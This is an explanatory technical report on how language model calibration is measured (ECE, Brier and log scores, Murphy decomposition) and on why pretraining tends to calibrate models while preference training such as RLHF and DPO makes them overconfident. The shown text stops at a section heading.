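# How calibration changes under human-feedback training and under training on resolved outcomes

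## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted things turn out to be true. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain, and if its forecasts at other probabilities match in the same way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). They can also attach a probability to an answer or a future event, and researchers can check those probabilities against the facts.

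Language models are often well calibrated after pretraining. Further training on human preferences reportedly damages this calibration, most famously in OpenAI's plots for GPT-4. Training that scores a model against actual outcomes reportedly improves it. Some people draw the hopeful conclusion from this contrast that a model trained on outcomes may report its own estimate instead of imitating a human consensus.

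Developers publish little evidence on how training changes calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds calibration results in none of them. The evidence therefore comes mainly from academic experiments, usually with smaller open models. The experiments differ in the training they study, the number they treat as the model's confidence and how they score it. These differences alone explain some apparent disagreements between papers.

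### The stages of training

In pretraining, a developer trains a model, called a pretrained or base model, to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes it usable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, describes the main post-training techniques. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions. Human-feedback training (RLHF, for "reinforcement learning from human feedback") rewards outputs that people prefer. In the standard method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far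 from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) bases the reward on a check instead of preferences, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

Real models go through several of these training stages in a row. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines, which run supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable-reward training. Comparing the base model with the finished one therefore can't show which stage harmed calibration. What is called human feedback also sometimes doesn't come directly from people. Of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in OLMo 3's DPO stage, 125,000 came from a heuristic, and in another 125,000 GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected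 responses from the outputs of 23 open models.

In their usual form, none of these post-training stages checks a model's stated probabilities against the truth. Raters may like or dislike a confident tone, but their preferences do not depend on whether the model's 90% claims come true 90% of the time. A plain correctness reward ignores confidence, so a right answer earns the same reward whether the model writes "99% sure" or "60% sure" after it. Some newer methods add this check. They are a form of outcome training, which rewards a model's answer or its probability according to what turned out to be true.

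### Three readings of confidence

A human forecaster usually gives one number, but a language model has at least three that could count as its confidence, and these can differ widely for the same answer.

The first measure of a model's confidence is the token probability. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and anyone with access to the output layer can read how much it gave the answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer, but badly for free text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the capital of France as an example. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but the model spreads its probability over them as separate strings.

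Sampled agreement avoids this by asking the model the same question many times. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second model to reduce each response to a short answer, then group matching responses and take the largest group's share as the confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions where 70% of its responses agree, the majority answer is right 70% of the time.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the probability the model writes in its response. It's the only one of these numbers that an ordinary user sees.

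The probability of the likeliest string, sampled agreement and stated confidence can differ for the same question. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40, gives two longer versions of the same answer 0.25 and 0.15, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over wrong answers. The likeliest string has a probability of 0.40, but sampled agreement will be near 0.80 because it counts all three versions as one answer. The model might write 95% when asked for its confidence. If it gets about 80% of such questions right, its sampled agreement is calibrated, the probability of its likeliest string is much too low, and its stated confidence is too high.

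A model's token probabilities, its written confidence and the agreement among its sampled answers may not match. Pretraining acts directly on token probabilities, whereas the written number is just more text, and *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that developers do not explicitly train language models to state their confidence. Sampled agreement can also mislead, because a model with a firm misconception will repeat it in every sample and score 100% agreement on a wrong answer.

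Without intervention, the confidence that models state tends to be high and nearly uniform. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered at a few high numbers for both right and wrong answers. Still, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier results in which stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probabilities for models that had been through human-feedback training.

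*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much calibration comparisons depend on procedure. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, giving 20 settings. They kept each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability (averaged over the answer's tokens to avoid penalizing long answers). After a bare question, the mean token score was 0.149, and the score was too low in 18 of the 20 settings. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability, the mean was 0.732, and the score was too high in all 20.

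With the same models and the same answers, the switch reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and it was weaker in base models. A claim that one measure is better calibrated than the other is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the prompt it used to obtain the token probability.

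*CALIBER* (2026) points out that some methods elicit the stated number before the model answers and others elicit it afterwards. The timing matters because a number given beforehand is a guess about whether the model will succeed, while one given afterwards is a judgment on a particular answer, with the reasoning already written out.

### Calibration error and the two proper scores

Scoring takes only two inputs per item: a probability $q_i$, however it is obtained, and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right (or the event happened) and 0 if not.

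Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure in work on language models. One sorts the $N$ items into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of items that turned out true:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\bar{y}_b - \bar{q}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$, and a bar over a symbol denotes its average within the bin. An ECE of 0.15 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average.

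ECE has a well-known flaw. A model that gets 70% of its answers right can assign 70% confidence to every answer and achieve an ECE of zero, even though those confidences don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also object that the result depends on how one chooses the bins. This is true, but perhaps less serious in practice than it sounds. When Kim and Kang swapped one ECE estimator for another, the gap between token and stated confidence shifted by 0.005 to 0.027, compared with 0.287 when they changed the prompt.

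The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

The log score is the average of $-\ln q_i$ for items that turned out true and $-\ln(1-q_i)$ for the rest. Lower scores are better. The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. A forecast of 99% for something that turns out false has a Brier score of 0.98, and raising the forecast to 99.99% barely increases the score because the maximum is 1. The same change doubles the log score from 4.6 to 9.2, and the log score has no maximum. Pretraining minimizes the log score on next-token predictions.

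Both are strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define these as rules under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she holds, and only by reporting that one. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose the forecaster holds that an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. With probability $p$ the event happens and she pays $(1-q)^2$. Otherwise she pays $q^2$. Her expected score and its derivative with respect to the report are

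$$L(q) = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2, \qquad L'(q) = -2p(1-q) + 2(1-p)q = 2(q-p).$$

The derivative is zero only at $q = p$, negative below that point and positive above it, so reporting $p$ is the unique optimum. The same steps for the log score give a derivative of $(q-p)/\bigl(q(1-q)\bigr)$, which also changes sign only at $q=p$.

Some plausible-looking scores can fail to reward honest reporting. If the absolute difference $|q-y|$ replaces the squared one, a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$ has an expected penalty of $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$. The derivative with respect to $q$ is $1-2p$, which does not depend on $q$, so the penalty is lowest at 0 or 1 unless $p=0.5$. A forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%, and training a model to minimize this penalty would make it overconfident.

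Rearranging the expected Brier score gives a form that is useful later on:

$$L(q) = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the lowest expected score any report can achieve, because it comes from chance in the outcome and not from the forecast. The second is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability. Wang and colleagues use a bound of this form to show how much bunched confidence raises the expected score. If a model has a 30% chance of being right but only reports 90% or more, its expected Brier score is at least $0.21 + 0.36 = 0.57$, compared with 0.21 if it reported 30%.

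The guarantee holds for the expected score, but a worse forecast can score better on a single outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, illustrates this with a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6. If a six comes up, that forecast gets a penalty of 0.69, while a forecast of 100% gets none. Averaged over many rolls, the penalty is 0.14 for the 1/6 forecast and 0.83 for the 100% forecast. A model trained on outcomes is scored on one at a time, so its training signal is noisy even when the scoring rule is perfect.

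### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score on its own doesn't reveal what a forecaster is good or bad at. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts. Group the forecasts by the value given, so that $n_k$ of them have the value $q_k$. Let $\bar{y}_k$ be the share of those that came true and $\bar{y}$ the share across all items, the base rate. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-\bar{y}_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

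The first term is calibration error, which is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies. The middle term measures how far the forecasts separate what happens from what doesn't, and it is subtracted because more separation is better. The last term is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the questions.

Murphy called the middle term "resolution". Forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its real-world answer becomes known, and the two senses are easily confused in work on training with resolved questions. The rest of this report therefore uses "discrimination" for Murphy's term, following Merkle and Hartman (2018), *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

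Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms simply, by comparing the original forecasts with two other sets. The first is a corrected set, in which each forecast value is replaced by how often the event happened when that value was given. If only 80% of the "95%" forecasts came true, they all become 80%. The second set gives the base rate every time. Calibration error is how much the Brier score improves from the original forecasts to the corrected ones. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate, and base-rate uncertainty is the base rate's own score. The same subtraction works for other scores, and Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) established the general result for proper scores.

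As Siegert's corrected forecasts show, anyone with enough past data can correct calibration error afterwards by relabelling the forecast probabilities. Relabelling doesn't improve discrimination, as the forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert note, because it adds no information about which events will happen. If a new training method lowers only calibration error, a simple statistical correction might have achieved the same result.

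A second measure of discrimination, common in machine learning, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen item that came true received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen item that didn't, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect ranking. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so adding ten points to every forecast does not change the AUROC.

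### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, four forecasters answer the same large set of questions. Half the questions have a true chance of resolving yes of 0.8 and half have a true chance of 0.2, so the base rate is 0.5 and base-rate uncertainty is 0.25.

| Forecast for the two halves | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
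| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0361 | 0.09 | 0.1961 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The forecaster who always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the individual questions. ECE ranks her level with the forecaster who gives 0.8 and 0.2, and ahead of the overconfident one who gives 0.95 and 0.05. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the overconfident forecaster ahead of her. Exaggerating adds 0.0225 to the overconfident forecaster's score, but telling the two kinds of question apart subtracts 0.09. The total is $0.0225 - 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825$, compared with 0.25 for the forecaster who always gives 0.5.

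In the last row, the two proper scores rank the forecasts differently. At 0.99 and 0.01, the forecaster still beats a constant 0.5 on the Brier score but does clearly worse on the log score, which penalizes her far more for the one question in five that goes against her. Under any proper score, reporting her true probabilities gives her the best expected score, but proper scores can differ in how heavily they penalize other reports.

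Training can improve ECE without improving discrimination. When Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier score of its stated confidence, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used values until it matched its average accuracy. It had not become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which ECE alone would not have shown.

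Murphy's split has two complications, which matter most for forecasting. Models can output many distinct probabilities, so analysts usually have to group them into bins first, and Siegert notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score. Merkle and Hartman point out that the base rate also depends on how the questions are phrased. In the example, each question with a true chance of 0.2 could be reversed, so that "Will the bill pass?" becomes "Will the bill fail?". Every question would then have a true chance of 0.8. The well-informed forecaster would give 0.8 throughout, and her Brier score would still be 0.16. But her discrimination would drop from 0.09 to 0 and her AUROC from 0.8 to 0.5, even though her knowledge hasn't changed.

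This problem mostly doesn't arise in question answering, where the outcome is always "the model's answer was right". For forecasts of real events, discrimination figures are comparable only between forecasters who faced the same questions in the same wording. The rewording doesn't change Brier scores, but comparing them still requires the same set of questions, since an easier set lowers everyone's score.

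## Why pretrained models are calibrated, and when theory expects this to fail

Pretraining minimizes the log score, a proper score that machine-learning papers call log loss or cross-entropy. A systematic gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy raises this loss, so training can lower the loss by closing the gap. Base models do tend to be well calibrated after pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the token probabilities of six base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) between about 0.04 and 0.10.

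A proper score alone doesn't explain why pretrained models are calibrated. It guarantees that the best possible predictor is calibrated, but no language model is close to being the best possible predictor of text. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where minimizing a proper loss produces a badly calibrated predictor. The inputs are numbers spread evenly from −3 to 1 in one class and from −1 to 3 in the other, so the right probability is 0.5 in the overlap and 0 or 1 outside it. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which gives the wrong probabilities. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but the miscalibrated curve has a lower log loss because it separates the classes better.

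### Calibration as the absence of easy improvements

A predictor can be far from the best possible and still be calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as changing every 70% to 60%, lowers its expected loss under a strictly proper score.

Logistic regression fails because it can't carry out the relabelling needed to calibrate its predictions. A large neural network plausibly can, since a few extra layers would be enough. A well-trained network should therefore already have made any improvement this simple.

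*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with one derivative. Suppose we take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything sums to 1. At $s=1$, the derivative of the log loss with respect to $s$ is the total probability the model gives those texts minus the share of real text that falls among them. If the two differ, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss. This checks calibration at only one threshold, so it is a weaker result than a low ECE.

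These arguments concern the loss on new data, not on the training examples. That may be why earlier image classifiers were often badly overconfident even though they too were trained on log loss. Developers fitted them to small datasets and often kept training them after the loss on new images had started to rise, because they cared about the error rate. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises.

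### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated next-token probabilities are enough to explain calibration on multiple-choice questions, but not why a model should also be calibrated about the meaning of a free-text answer. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for sampled agreement, where the model's confidence is the total probability of all the wordings of its most common answer.

Their example is a model that is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by shifting probability away from every string in its top class. To see by how much, let $v$ be the confidence and $a$ the accuracy, multiply the probability of each string in the top class by $e^t$, and rescale. The expected log loss changes by

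$$\Delta(t) = \ln(1 - v + v e^{t}) - a t, \qquad \Delta'(0) = v - a.$$

The slope of $\Delta$ at $t=0$ is the gap between the confidence $v$ and the accuracy $a$. Since $\Delta$ is convex, leaving the model unchanged is best only when $v=a$. If confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, the best adjustment multiplies the top class's probability by about 0.64 before rescaling. This lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces log loss by about 0.023 per question, regardless of how many wordings the answer has.

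Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping strings, a model is calibrated on its top answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, even if the size of the adjustment depends on the model's confidence. They also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model is one whose loss these adjustments can lower only slightly.

The result applies only to the model's top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all the answers at once would involve a much larger family of adjustments, which Nakkiran and colleagues think is too large for a model to learn. So they don't expect a base model that is calibrated on its top answer to be fully calibrated on its second and third answers.

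### The conjectured steps

The equivalence is a theorem, but it doesn't establish that real models have run out of such adjustments. To reach that conclusion, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no loss reduction that the model could easily have learned. This assumption is plausible, and *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) partially proves it by showing that minimizing the loss over all networks of a given size yields calibration. The proof relies on a lemma that correcting a calibration violation of size $\beta$ reduces squared loss by at least $\beta^2$. For example, if a model's confidence is 10 points too high throughout, correcting it reduces the loss by at least 0.01. But the proof is about the network with the lowest loss, which training may not find.

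It also isn't obvious which adjustments are easy for a language model. The adjustment applies to whole answers, whereas the model chooses one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of its opening words, before "Paris" has appeared. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probability of each next token is proportional to its original probability multiplied by

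$$1 + (e^{t} - 1)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the chance that the finished answer will be in the top class if the model writes that token next. An opening such as "The" could lead to Paris or to another city, so its $g$ is somewhere in between, and the adjustment changes its probability less than that of an opening that almost always leads to Paris.

A model that can already compute its initial confidence and these values of $g$ needs only a small additional circuit to make the adjustment. This shows that the model could represent the adjustment, but not that training would produce it.

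The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict its own distribution of answers before it writes anything. It needs to predict, for example, that it would answer "Paris" about 70% of the time, but it doesn't need to identify the right answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on five Qwen2.5 base models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They sampled 50 answers to each question from each model, then trained a LoRA adapter (a small add-on to the model) to produce the same distribution of final answers directly from the question. Where the adapter came close to that distribution, the original model was usually well calibrated. This supports the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and response style. In all but one of the combinations where the adapter did poorly, the model reasoned step by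 step, so the test mostly shows that reasoning behaves differently from answering directly.

### What the experiments found

In their main experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two maths datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question they drew 50 responses and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE. They prompted the models to answer in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or, on the maths datasets only, after working through the problem (chain-of-thought).

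They made three predictions:

1. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
2. Training on preferences or rewards can break this calibration, because it doesn't minimize a proper loss on text.
3. Chain-of-thought reasoning can also break it, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

The last two are weaker than the first. They cover cases where the explanation for calibration stops applying, but a model could still be calibrated in those cases for some other reason.

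Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Calibration error had no clear link to model size, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Because information about training is often missing, Nakkiran and colleagues also used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Earlier studies of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the result may be specific to calibration measured by agreement among sampled answers. It still fits the theory, because a weak model can give scattered answers to a hard question, and its low agreement then matches its low accuracy.

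Good calibration on every dataset is also a stronger result than good calibration on average. A model could be calibrated on average while being overconfident about trivia and underconfident about maths, because the errors cancel out. The theory rules this out only if the model can easily distinguish the kinds of question, which is probably true of these four datasets.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The most informative comparison separates the training stages by using three versions of Mistral-7B, which are the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory would suggest this result, since supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss, as pretraining does, and DPO doesn't. However,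 the comparison covers only one family of models.

Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning" in the first version of the paper, and more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the 2026 conference abstract. The Mistral comparison suggests that the later wording is too broad, because it also covers supervised fine-tuning.

### Reasoning and long texts

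Base models that reasoned before answering maths questions were, surprisingly, underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the model's attempts. If 60% of a model's attempts at each problem are right and the rest make various mistakes, the most common answer is right almost every time, but the model's confidence is only 60%.

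The model could lower its loss by giving more probability to reasoning that ends in the most common answer. To do so, it would have to predict that answer from the start, and it usually can't do that without doing the reasoning. When the same base models had to answer immediately, they got fewer problems right but were calibrated.

Later evidence complicates the prediction about reasoning. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven science and maths datasets, with average response lengths from 286 to 2,403 tokens. Confidence measured by agreement among ten sampled answers remained well calibrated. They left out base models because those models handled the long-form tasks poorly, so the result doesn't directly address the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base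 models.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, which does seem to conflict with Müller and colleagues' results. The difference could partly come from how the two papers measure calibration. Müller and colleagues summarize their results with the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be just as high if every confidence were 20 points too low. However, they also report that their calibration plots look good. Overall, it seems that reasoning can break calibration but often doesn't.

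Base models are more clearly miscalibrated on long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare a model's entropy, its average uncertainty per token as it writes, with its log loss on human text. The two should match. The team had base models continue the start of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a coding solution for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but their entropy kept rising.

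The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text that someone else wrote. When it generates text, it continues from its own output, including its mistakes, so the text looks less and less like the training data.

Larger models barely reduce this error for ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues estimate that, at a typical rate of improvement, reducing it by a factor of ten would take about ten billion times as much data. The error falls faster for code.

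In principle, one could fix the problem without raising the log loss by adjusting the probabilities of whole texts at once, but this requires normalizing over every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that a more tractable method exists if one can predict how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each candidate token, though it is still impractical. This looks like the same obstacle as in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a helpful adjustment exists but requires the model to predict too much about text it hasn't written yet.

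### What base models are calibrated to

The log loss measures how well a model predicts the text in its training data, whether or not that text is true. Suppose a question appears many times in the data, in contexts the model can't tell apart, and 30% of the answers repeat a misconception. The loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 30%. If all the answers repeat it, the loss is lowest at 100%.

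On most trivia and maths questions, the most common answer in the training data matches the answer key, so calibration to the text looks the same as calibration to the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect this to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and say that poor calibration there would be consistent with their theory. Kalai and colleagues point out that large training sets contain many factual errors, which base models may reproduce.

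## How human-feedback training makes models overconfident

Human-feedback training (RLHF) optimizes a reward instead of the log loss, so the theory that explains calibration in base models no longer applies. This training can make a model overconfident in two separate ways. The reward can push token probabilities towards 0 and 1, so that the model gives its answers higher probabilities than its accuracy warrants. The reward model can also favor responses that sound confident, which trains the model to express more confidence in its text. Most of the early evidence concerns token probabilities.

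### How a reward sharpens token probabilities

In standard RLHF, the developer looks for the distribution of responses $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for a response $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln\bigl(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\bigr)$ over the new model's responses, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the developer penalizes drift from the starting model. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

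$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is highest when the numerator is proportional to the denominator, so the best distribution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same optimum.

Suppose a calibrated base model gives 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to the other on a large group of questions, and the likelier answer is right on 70% of them. The reward model always scores the likelier answer 1 point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of the likelier answer rise from about 2.33 to $2.33 \times e^{2} \approx 17.2$, a probability of about 0.945. The top answer stays the same on every question, so its accuracy is still 70%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.245 and the expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.27.

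The model in this example becomes overconfident even if raters don't prefer confident answers, because the reward is higher for the answer the model was already most likely to give, whether that answer is right or wrong.

A reward doesn't necessarily have this effect. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, where new evidence adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds. If the reward model had independent information about which answer was right, and the reward gap divided by $\beta$ equalled the log-likelihood ratio of that information, the trained model would be more accurate and still calibrated. But standard preference training has no step that sets $\beta$ to match how informative the reward is about the truth.

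A small $\beta$ makes the effect extreme. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a reward model that perfectly captures how people's preferences divide. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another and the starting model is neutral, training with $\beta = 1$ makes it give the popular answer 70% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that answer over 99% of the time, which is called preference collapse. But when the reward model is inaccurate, as real ones often are, a well-chosen $\beta$ can partly correct the scale of its scores.

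*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the collapse to the KL penalty, which combines two incentives. One favors responses that the starting model found likely, and the other favors variety (entropy) in the new model's responses. The proposed repair, Soft Preference Learning, gives them separate weights. With a weight of $\alpha$ on entropy and $\beta$ on likelihood, the optimum becomes

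$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha},$$

which is the ordinary optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. In the example above, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to about 1.68 brings the model's confidence back from 0.945 to 0.7.

Preference training also moves a model away from the text that pretraining taught it to predict. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) starts from an idealized model that matches the distribution of human responses exactly. Reweighting the responses towards what people prefer moves the model away from that distribution, and so does reweighting them towards what people dislike. A base model's calibration comes from matching its training text, so any such reweighting could make calibration worse, although a reward with enough information about the truth could compensate.

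### When a change of temperature can undo the damage

Temperature is a setting that rescales a model's probabilities. At temperature $T$, each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it.

Suppose the reward rises with the model's own log-probability, so that $r(y) = c \ln \pi_0(y)$ for some positive $c$. The optimum is then

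$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + c/\beta}.$$

Training has exactly the same effect as lowering the base model's temperature, and setting $T = 1 + c/\beta$ recovers the original probabilities.

Human raters may produce rewards roughly like this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", in which annotators prefer familiar text to novel alternatives. A base model also tends to give familiar text a high probability.

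If the reward follows some other pattern, one temperature may not be enough to restore calibration. The table below compares a reward that rises with log-probability with one that always scores the more likely of two answers 1 point higher, at $\beta = 0.5$. Both rewards raise a confidence of 0.7 to 0.945, and a temperature of 3.36 brings it back to 0.7. The base model is calibrated, so the first column is also its accuracy.

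| Base model's confidence | Trained, reward rises with log-probability | Same, at temperature 3.36 | Trained, constant reward gap | Same, at temperature 3.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.945 | 0.70 | 0.945 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.78 |

With the constant gap, the corrected model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Questions answered with 0.55 confidence would need a temperature of about 11, while those answered with 0.90 would need about 1.9. Temperature also doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't help where the reward has put a wrong answer ahead of a right one.

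The calculation is exact when the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, changing the temperature at each token isn't the same as raising the probability of the whole answer to a power, so the correction is less predictable.

### The early measurements

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and used the log-probabilities of the options A, B, C and D to measure the model's confidence in each. It grouped the options by confidence and plotted how often those in each group were right. The pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

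RLHF did not make the model less knowledgeable. OpenAI found that the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, improved considerably after RLHF. This is what we would expect from sharpening, which changes confidence a lot but changes the choice of answer little. But OpenAI published almost no detail about the training, so we can't tell from the plots which part of post-training worsened calibration, or whether changing the temperature would have restored it.

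A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had tried that repair at the AI company Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mainly studied base models, which they found well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed lettered answer options. In a quick side experiment, they tested a version trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It looked very miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

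The same temperature worked for all three, which suggests that the training sharpened the probabilities fairly uniformly. In the formula above, a temperature of 2.5 means RLHF multiplied the log-odds by 2.5, which would turn a confidence of 0.7 into about 0.89. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

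Sharpened token probabilities aren't necessarily a mistake. If a model's evidence favors A over B by 80% to 20%, a helpful assistant should say A every time, not four times out of five. After RLHF, a token probability is closer to the chance that the model will choose an answer than to the chance that the answer is right. This is a reason not to treat the GPT-4 plots as evidence that RLHF destroys what a model knows, or to use an RLHF model's token probabilities as its confidence without correcting them.

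### Which stage does the damage

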